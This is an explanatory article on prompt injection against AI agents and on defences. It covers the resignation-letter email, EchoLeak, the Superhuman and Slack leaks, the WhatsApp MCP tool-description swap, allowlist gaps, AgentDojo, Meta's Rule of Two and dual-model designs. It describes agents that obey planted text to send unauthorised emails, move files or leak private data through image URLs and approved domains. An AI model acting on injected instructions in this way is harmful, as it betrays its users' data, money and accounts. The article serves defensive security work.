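# Hardening AI applications against prompt injection, and the part played by offensive testing

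## What prompt injection is and what hardening can achieve

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker places text where the model will read it, worded to make the model depart from what its user or developer asked. The problem became more serious as developers connected models to mailboxes, browsers, files and payment systems, because a misled model can then take actions as well as give bad answers. Hardening an application means changing its design, its model or the checks around it so that such attacks succeed less often or do less damage. Much of the evidence on whether hardening works comes from red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

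OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such attack, which the company's own automated attacker found in testing. The target was an assistant that operates a user's web browser and can use their email. The attacker sent the user an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant came across the planted email, treated its contents as a legitimate instruction, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. The attack required only the ability to send the user an email and did not depend on any mistake by the user.

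### How an agent comes to act on a stranger's text

An assistant of this sort is an agent: a language model that works in a loop and acts through tools. It acts by producing a tool call, a structured request to run a function, such as sending an email, with named arguments such as the recipient and the body. In a simplified version of the resignation case, with functions in place of mouse clicks, the loop runs like this:

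1. The user makes a request in ordinary language: write an out-of-office reply.
2. The application passes the request to the model, together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each available tool.
3. The model produces a tool call, for instance one that lists recent messages.
4. Ordinary software outside the model runs the function and returns the result, which includes the text of the messages.
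5. The application adds that result to everything the model has read so far, and the model produces its next step: another tool call, or a final answer.

The attack enters at step 4 and takes effect at step 5, when the model chooses its next action based on one long text that the attacker partly wrote. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. It treats the user, the model and the surrounding software as trusted, but not anything a tool returns, since an outsider may have written it and the agent cannot tell from the text alone. The attacker may want a tool call that the user never requested, or a requested call with one argument changed, such as the account number on a payment.

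### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate a sentence and instead followed an order inside it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and named it after SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases. Within days, Twitter users were hijacking a recruitment company's bot that replied to any post about remote work. These were direct injections, in which the attacker types directly into the application and overrides its developer's instructions. They matter most when the application can give users something they should not have, such as an unauthorised discount from a sales chatbot.

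Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the application will later retrieve for someone else, without prompting the model directly. They showed that hidden text on a web page could change the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside it. They also warned that an assistant able to both read and send email could spread an injection from mailbox to mailbox, like a computer worm. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy demonstrated a similar attack in Microsoft Word, which Willison recounts in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Word's Copilot assistant copy them into the document it was drafting, which then carried them onward.

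Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, a user persuades a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) distinguishes the two, and *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that confusing them is harmful because developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to provide a napalm recipe conclude that it is an embarrassment for the model vendor and doesn't concern them. The techniques overlap, since a jailbreaker may also imitate a more trusted source of text. But in an indirect injection the user is the victim, and the attack harms their data, money or accounts.

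### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A careless program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so if the visitor types SQL syntax into a name field, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the input, and the database fixes the command's structure before filling in the input as a value, so nothing the visitor types can become a command.

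In 2022, Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but injections in the input field still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he had added a note to the original post calling the two-slot solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

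Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difficulty of separating instructions from data to the lack of a formal grammar in English. SQL has one, so a parser can decide which characters belong to the command. "Please send the invoice by Friday" is an instruction if the user types it, but only information if it appears in an email the user wants summarised. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and the effect isn't limited to instructions from the right person.

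Applications wrap each passage in role tags, which mark it as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that a passage's style can override these tags inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they removed the tags from a short conversation about gardening and wrapped all of it in user tags. The classifiers still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.

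That case study used one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same confusion also predicted real failures. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attack success rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. These results suggest that today's tags are only one of several cues models use to tell who is speaking, and that an attacker can forge the others. They don't rule out a future training method that would let models tell reliably.

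The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C. It points out that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, with no separate category for instructions. David C prefers a different comparison from classical security, the "confused deputy", a privileged program that an unprivileged outsider tricks into using its privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" one.

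### Three places to put a defence

Model-level defences are meant to make the model disregard injected instructions. A developer can put markers around untrusted content or repeat the user's request after it. Untrusted content is anything that someone other than the user or developer could have written. The model's maker can also train it to give less authority to text from tools.

Detectors are separate checks that look for signs of an injection in the content or the agent's behaviour, then remove the suspect text or stop the run. A detector is often a language model or a smaller classifier, so an attacker can try to fool it too.

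System-level defences leave the model as fallible as it is and limit which actions can happen, whatever the text has persuaded it to do. A rule that an agent summarising email may not send any is a simple case. Such a rule need not recognise an attack, but somebody has to work out beforehand what the agent legitimately needs to do. (Ma and colleagues draw the lines a little differently, and count some training methods as system-level.)

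### How researchers measure an attack and a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of either attempts or test cases in which the attacker succeeds. The two can differ widely. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have produced at least one success about 99% of the time. Some cases are evidently much harder to attack than others, so one rate can't be calculated from the other.

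Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes when nobody is attacking. Evaluations should report it alongside every attack success rate, because an agent can resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

A static attack is a fixed set of injection texts, written without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack changes in response to how the defended system behaves. Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often. In one of their set-ups, Ma and colleagues found that the detector PIGuard stopped every static attack but let 28.0% through once the attacker could revise its text.

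Many of the published figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark made up of simulated applications with working tools and dummy data. A user task is a request, such as paying a bill saved in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task in an application with every injection task there, and plants the injection in something the agent will read while doing the user task, such as an email or a web page. The 2024 version had 629 such pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and the whole increase comes from new attacker goals in the workspace suite.

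| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals, 2024 | Pairs, 2024 | Pairs, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Ordinary code determines whether an attack succeeded by checking the state of the simulated application after the run, such as whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

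Papers measure attack success and utility differently. *Render Before Reading* (2026) separates strict success, where the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right arguments, from a relaxed count that includes botched attempts. Papers also report utility under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues credit the agent only if it finishes the user's task without harmful side effects. *SecOPD* scores the user's task and the attacker's separately, so a run in which the agent completes both can raise both scores.

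Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, since it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular one. Many papers instead run the attack that ships with it, including *The Agent Knew* (2026) and, for its AgentDojo figures, *SecOPD*. A low attack success rate in such a test shows only that the defence stops a text that has been public for two years.

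### What hardening can aim at

The most obvious aim of hardening is to make fewer attacks succeed, and models have improved a good deal in this respect. In a public challenge that Willison describes, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned of its programming agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where a separate model reviews each action before it runs. None of the 720 injection attempts against the company's three newest models succeeded.

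Hardening also aims to reduce the harm that a successful injection can do. In January 2026 Willison reported that an injection in one email could make the assistant Superhuman AI send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker. The application leaked the text by loading an image from a web address that contained it. This was possible because the application allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms. Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which the data leaves. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, takes this approach across the product by restricting outgoing network requests. OpenAI says that injections can still enter and distort an answer.

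The most ambitious aim of hardening is a guarantee, which is feasible only for particular actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to a named colleague, and the application fixes the sequence of tool calls and the recipient before the agent reads the calendar. An injection in a calendar entry can then corrupt the body of the email, but it cannot change the recipient. Restricting actions in this way doesn't protect the agent's judgement, however. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing whose hidden text gets the agent to recommend that hotel, which requires no forbidden action.

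In offensive testing, one working attack proves that a defence can fail, but a failed attack is evidence only about that attacker, with that budget and those ideas. None of the 720 attempts on Claude Code succeeded. Even if they were independent random draws from everything an attacker might try, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and real attackers do not choose at random. Later the same month Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. It led the agent to download an archive and unknowingly run a malicious file from it. A reader objected to Willison that this was not strictly prompt injection, since the model never obeyed a planted instruction. The reader was right about the term, but the attack can harm the computer's owner either way.

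Both OpenAI and the NCSC advise against waiting for a complete fix. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. The company expects to keep lowering the risk by finding attacks before outsiders do. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) who works for a security vendor, also called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem in a June 2026 talk. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Fogel urged defenders to focus on limiting what an agent can do after an injection.

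David C writes in a post for the NCSC that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and that the realistic goal is to reduce its likelihood and impact. David C warns buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims to "stop" the attack, and also concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a conclusion OpenAI's post does not draw.

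## Finding what an attacker can reach, and removing what the application does not need

A misled model can do only what its application allows, so limiting the damage starts with finding out what that is. Some of the application's abilities may turn out to be ones nobody needs, and removing those is the cheapest defence there is. The job has four steps:

1. List every source of text that the application reads, including whatever its own tools return.
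2. Mark who can write to each source.
3. List every action the application can take and every way data can leave it.
4. Trace each path that runs from text an outsider can write to an action that would do harm.

For example, a small company's accounts office might use an AI assistant to pay invoices. The assistant reads the office mailbox, opens attached invoices, finds each supplier's bank details in the company's list, and pays through the company's bank. It can also reply to emails, open links (some suppliers send a link to an invoice instead of a file), and update the list when a supplier's details change. Each morning an employee asks it to deal with the new invoices.

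### Sources, and who can write to them

| What the assistant reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions, employee's request | The company |
| Emails and attached invoices | Anyone who has the address |
| Linked web pages | Whoever runs the site, and anyone who can post on it |
| Supplier list | Employees, and the assistant itself |
| Bank statements | The bank, and anyone who pays the company and fills in a payment reference |
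| Descriptions and results of tools | Whoever runs each tool, and whoever wrote the data it returns |

The assistant edits the supplier list based on emails, so an outsider's text can sit in what looks like an internal record for weeks before the assistant reads it as the company's own data. Salesforce had this problem with a public web form for sales enquiries. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes how researchers from the security firm Noma submitted instructions through the form in 2025, and Salesforce's agent followed them when an employee later asked about the enquiry.

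Websites need the same care, because a reputable site may publish text by strangers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found 2,124 injections in material that outside contributors had posted on just 25 sites, such as job postings. About 70% of all the injections in the study were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. The inventory should therefore record what the application passes to the model, which may be much more than a person sees on the screen.

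A tool's results belong on the list even when the provider is trustworthy. In December 2026 a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had responded to ordinary queries with a long block of English addressed to the AI agent running them. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained requests for the computer's login name, its public internet address and the agent's operating instructions. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data. The developer had confirmed that the connection's security certificate was valid, but a certificate only establishes who sent a text, not whether it is safe to obey.

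### Actions, exits and the paths between them

The assistant's obvious actions are paying, replying, editing the supplier list and opening web pages. The ways data can leave are easier to miss, because a web address can carry data, as it did in the Superhuman leak. Opening a page or loading an image at that address sends the data to the site's server, where the owner can read it in the log. Willison points out that a link shown to the user can also leak data if the user clicks it.

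Features built for other purposes can also let data out. In 2025 Abi Raghuram found that the search tool in Notion, a note-taking product, accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a "search" could send a client list to an attacker. In *Security Advisory*, Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, showed that an agent posting in a private Slack channel could leak data outside the organisation, because Slack fetches a preview of any link that someone posts.

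For the invoice assistant, tracing the paths produces a list like this:

| The injection arrives in | The assistant then | The harm |
|---|---|---|
| An email or invoice | Makes a payment | Money goes to the attacker's account |
| An invoice | Changes a supplier's bank details | The next routine payment goes to the attacker |
| An email | Searches the mailbox, then replies or opens a link | The attacker receives private mail |
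| An email | Puts an image in its answer to the employee | Private data leaks when the image loads |
| An invoice | Reports that a bill is overdue | The employee makes a bad decision |

The company can cut several of these at once. Employees can edit the supplier list themselves. The assistant can display its answers as plain text, without images, and suppliers can attach their invoices instead of linking to them. The company can also restrict replies to addresses already on file.

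The first path remains open after all of them, because the assistant's job requires it to read an amount that an outsider wrote and then pay it. The last path also remains open because, like the hotel recommendation, it requires no forbidden action.

### Two rules for cutting paths

Willison published the first rule in June 2025 and called it the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker's instructions arrive in the untrusted content, and the outside channel carries the private data to the attacker. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails, however readily the model follows injected instructions.

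Willison generally finds the outside channel the easiest of the three to remove, since an agent that can't read private data or incoming text is often useless. He objects to keeping all three and relying on a product that filters out injections. Vendors of these products advertise catching, say, 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

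The trifecta is easy to build by accident. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to agents, lets users combine tools from different makers, none of whom can fix the combination. A single tool can also create it. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code as well as public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish changes.

Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker could use an invoice to make the assistant pay the wrong account without stealing any data.

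Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" includes payments, deletions and edits. A session starts with no earlier text in the model's context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. The reasoning resembles Willison's. A serious attack usually has to get from A through B to C, so leaving out any one property blocks that path.

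Meta works the rule through for an assistant that handles email. Each pair of properties leaves a different gap:

| Properties kept | Meta's restriction | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | An attacker takes over a trusted account, or a friend forwards a stranger's text |
| A and C | The assistant has no sensitive data or systems | An attacker misuses the actions themselves, for instance to send spam |
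| A and B | Mail goes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The assistant gives a false summary, or the person approves without reading |

Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap of A and C "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private, and that an exception for this pair would complicate a simple rule. Meta's researchers accepted the criticism and relabelled the diagram. They describe the rule as a minimum level of security, not a sufficient one.

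Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then, in the same session, gain access to internal systems, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate. The loss has to be permanent because any hostile text the agent read is still in the model's context. Starting a new session removes that text only if the agent hasn't saved it somewhere, such as in its notes or, for the invoice assistant, in the supplier list.

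The invoice assistant needs all three properties, so the company must either supervise its payments or divide the work. One session, unable to make payments, could read an invoice and pass on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. A second session could look up the supplier's account in a list that no email can change, and pay it. An attacker could still inflate the amount, but could no longer choose who receives it. Several published design patterns divide work this way.

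### Permissions, separate accounts and sandboxes

OpenAI, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without defining what it may do there. If the invoice assistant logs in to the bank as the finance manager, it can do everything the finance manager can. If it has its own login, the bank can restrict it to existing payees and cap each payment and the daily total. Nothing an attacker writes in an email changes those limits. For programming agents, Willison likewise recommends credentials that work only on test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little from them.

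A restriction has to cover every way of reaching the thing it protects. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Antigravity's file-reading tools would not open a file of secret keys, so the model read it with a command-line instruction instead.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that holds only the files and connections the agent needs. If the keys aren't in it, the agent has no other way to reach them. For an agent that does research on the web, Meta similarly suggests a browser with no saved logins. If that browser is hijacked, it can't read the user's mail or spend their money, but it also can't run errands that need an account. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) concluded, after a small number of runs of the attack on Claude Code's auto mode, that automatic approval is no substitute for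 isolation. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

Isolation does little to prevent harm that an agent can do through tools it is allowed to use. The invoice assistant could run in a perfect sandbox and still pay a fraudster, because the sandbox has to let it connect to the bank.

### Limits on outgoing connections

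Lists of permitted destinations are attractive because ordinary software can enforce them without relying on a model's judgment, but their details can leave gaps, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack that researchers at Aim Security developed in January 2025. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential details into the web address of an image. The image loaded automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

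Three controls stood in the way:

- A detector screened incoming text for injections. The researchers worded theirs as an ordinary request to the human recipient, and the detector missed it.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of the two standard ways of writing them.
- The browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch other addresses on request, so the data travelled out through Microsoft's own service.

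Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which an injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. That claim is generous, since EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration and Willison lists similar reports against commercial products going back to April 2023. Their main recommendation, to keep email from outside the company separate from internal documents, is sound, although answers would sometimes miss something relevant. Separation cuts the mapped path near its start, whereas the link filter and the domain list acted only after Copilot had put the secrets in its answer.

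Other products had comparable gaps in their outgoing limits, all of which Willison recorded:

| Product and date of report | The limit | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images only from approved domains | One approved domain had expired, and researchers registered it |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Browsing only on approved domains | The default list included a public service that records incoming requests |
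| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Traffic only to approved domains | Anthropic's own service was on the list, and an attacker could have files uploaded to their own account there |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Email without approval only to the user's own inbox | The messages could load outside images when the user opened them |
| Claude chat, July 2026 | No web addresses of the model's own making | The model could follow links on pages it had opened, so a site with a link for each letter let it spell out the user's name |

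Allowing a domain is as risky as the most harmful thing an outsider can do there. Anthropic closed the last of these gaps by stopping Claude's web tool from following links in pages it had fetched. The invoice assistant needs to reach only the bank and the mail server, but the mail server can deliver to anyone, so the company has to restrict recipients as well as domains.

Strict limits also make an application less useful. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode was "not meant for everyone" because users give up some functions. Willison welcomed the mode but inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined data thief.

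### Asking the user to confirm

When a task needs all three properties, Meta's rule relies on confirmation, which leaves the final decision to a person. There is little good evidence that people make this decision well. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code. Partway through each session, a permission request for a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89%.

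Anthropic published these figures while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. Testers in a paid study may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files. No group saw only a few requests, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was fatigue from constant clicking and how much was not recognising the danger. But even with these limitations, 13.6% is so low that routine approval is hardly a strong control. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people constantly, but still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

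Even an attentive user can judge only what the dialog displays. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), by Invariant Labs, a company that sells protection for agents, describes an attack on the programming assistant Cursor. The researchers connected Cursor to two MCP servers, programs that supply tools to an agent. One was a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a harmless-looking tool. After the user approved this tool, the attacker's server changed the tool's description to instruct the agent to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker and add the user's chat history to them. The agent never had to call the attacker's tool, because an agent reads the descriptions of all its tools before it chooses one.

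Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog identified the recipient only by a phone number, which few people would check. The visible text was a short greeting, and the stolen messages were past the right-hand edge, where a user would see them only by scrolling sideways. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because its code did nothing harmful. A list of permitted domains would also have failed, because the data left through WhatsApp, which the user wanted the agent to use.

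In a second experiment, the researchers used no malicious server. They sent the target a WhatsApp message containing an injection, which the agent read when it listed recent chats, and it then leaked the user's contacts. This attack took more work, perhaps because models give less authority to a tool's results than to its description. Invariant Labs reported that both attacks worked but gave no success rates. Allowing messages only to people the user has chosen would have stopped both. Asking the user to approve a tool again whenever its description changes would at least have given them a chance to notice the first.

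For the invoice assistant, ordinary code should build the confirmation from the payment's actual arguments, not from the model's description of it. The employee needs to see the supplier's name as it appears on the company's list, the full amount, and whether the account or amount differs from the usual one. Automatic policies can approve routine payments, so that the employee has fewer decisions to make and more reason to look at each one. If the original request is as vague as "deal with the new invoices", there is little to compare a payment with.

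### Attacks in the wild

Most of these cases are demonstrations by researchers. There is less data on what real attackers do, and the best of it concerns public websites. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found about 3,300 more through search engines that scan internet-connected servers.

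Many of these injections were not criminal. Site operators wrote 81% of those in the crawl, while user comments and other posts accounted for under 2%. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify bots, and about 1,500 to manipulate reputations. The researchers also tested how often models obeyed injections, in 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarised web pages. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

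These figures probably undercount the more skilful attacks, because the search looked for 3,963 known phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions. It might well have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like an ordinary business request. A crawl of public pages also doesn't cover email, which is the main way into the invoice assistant.

Google scanned several monthly crawls and reported in April 2026 that injections in its malicious category had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, and the crawls left out most social media. The attempts to steal data were few and crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the methods researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered this report and one from the security vendor Forcepoint, under a headline rather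 stronger than Google's conclusion. Neither Google's scan nor the one by Khodayari and colleagues could count victims, because finding a planted instruction doesn't show whether any agent obeyed it.

Evidence about email comes mainly from companies that sell email security. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by one such company, Proofpoint, describes tools for sale on criminal forums that hide injections in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Prices start at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are worth adding to any list of sources because they can appear in a calendar before the recipient has accepted them. An advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works, and Proofpoint says that most reporting still comes from researchers rather than observed attacks. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch to deceiving AI systems while deceiving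 people still works so well.

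## Choosing a design that limits what injected text can change

Even after the company has removed every tool and outgoing connection it can spare, the invoice assistant still has to read text from strangers and then make payments. The next step is to design that process so that the text cannot control what happens. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this.

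All six rest on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects on the system or its environment. The principle also covers what the agent writes, because a link or image in its answer can leak data without a tool call.

The paper's abstract describes the patterns as having "provable resistance" to prompt injection, while the body describes them as patterns that "mitigate — if not entirely eliminate" the risk. The body's wording is more accurate because most of the patterns leave an attacker some influence. Willison (2025), commenting on the paper in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggests that designers should assume anyone who gets text into a model's input controls everything the model then writes, including its tool calls.

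### What a proof can cover

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, turned a strict form of the principle into a theorem and checked the proof by computer. The theorem compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but a model that never obeys untrusted text. If an injection lets an attacker tell whether the user's secret is *s*₁ or *s*₂, the real agent counts as secure only when some input would let the attacker tell them apart on the reference agent too.

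For example, a user might want a calendar assistant to tell anyone who requests a meeting when the user is free. An injection that extracts those times doesn't count as a leak, because a genuine request would have obtained them too. An injection causes a leak only if it extracts something that no genuine request would have produced, such as a password reset code.

Dongol proved that an agent is secure in this sense if it permanently loses every tool an injection could call, no later than its first untrusted read. If an agent reads an email and then a secret while it can still send messages, an injection in the email can make it leak the secret.

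The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, at a moment that doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It covers only leaks, not other harms such as a payment to the wrong account. It also doesn't measure usefulness, so an agent that isn't allowed to do anything would pass. The invoice assistant would lose the ability to pay as soon as it opened an invoice. Most of the patterns let one component read and another act so that work can continue after that point.

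### Action-selector

In this pattern, the model reads a request in ordinary language, picks an action from a list the developer wrote, and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot could fetch a link to the last order when a customer asks about a parcel, or point to the settings page when a customer forgets a password. An action may also have blanks for the model to fill in, as in a prepared database query.

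Retrieved content never reaches the model, so indirect injections in that content can't affect it. The user's request does reach it, and a hostile request (or one that the user pasted from a hostile website) can make the model choose the wrong action or fill in a blank wrongly. These errors are harmless only if every action on the list is safe for that user to run. The model also can't do anything that requires reading retrieved content or the results of its actions, such as summarising an email, answering a question about a document, or noticing that an action failed and trying another.

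### Plan-then-execute

In this design, the agent writes a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the surrounding software refuses any call not on the list. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) divides the job between a planner, which produces the plan in a structured format, and an executor, which carries it out. A verifier can check the plan, preferably with a different prompt or model so that it doesn't repeat the planner's mistakes.

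Unlike an action-selector, the model may read what the tools return and use it to fill in the details of later calls. An injection can't add a call, but it can influence those details. The risk depends on the request. In the earlier example of a schedule emailed to a named colleague, the planner can write the recipient into the plan. When the user says "reply with the information the sender wants", the planner has to leave the contents open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the sender's email could then make the assistant look up further sensitive information and hide it in the reply as invisible characters.

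A plan can do harm even when each step looks harmless. In their example, an assistant that tidies a user's files has committed to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

The pattern doesn't work for tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a system of fixed plans and lists three groups of tasks that the system can't handle: open-ended research, finding and repairing the cause of an outage, and creative work that goes through rounds of revision.

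### Map-reduce

The map-reduce pattern is named after a method of processing large datasets in pieces. The agent gives each untrusted document to a separate copy of the model, which has no dangerous tools and must answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. If a model combines them, software first checks that each answer has the required format.

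Suppose a user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, and the agent emails the files identified as invoices. Injected text in a file can cause that file to be sent, but an attacker could achieve the same result by writing a real invoice. The injected text can't change the decision about any other file or make the agent search for something else.

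The method of combining answers needs care, because one extreme answer can distort an average. The pattern also can't handle tasks that depend on reading several documents together, such as working out from a long correspondence what two parties finally agreed.

### Dual model

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the arrangement that map-reduce and several later designs build on. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the work goes like this:

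1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it under the label $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the label.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller passes the actual text to the quarantined model and stores its summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

An injection in the email that takes over the quarantined model completely still can't call a tool, but it can change the summary. Willison gives the example of a summary that tells the user to copy a block of scrambled text into an attacker's website. He called his own solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets raw text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

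Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw he had missed, which he describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, so it asks the quarantined model for the address. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model then sends the document there without seeing the address.

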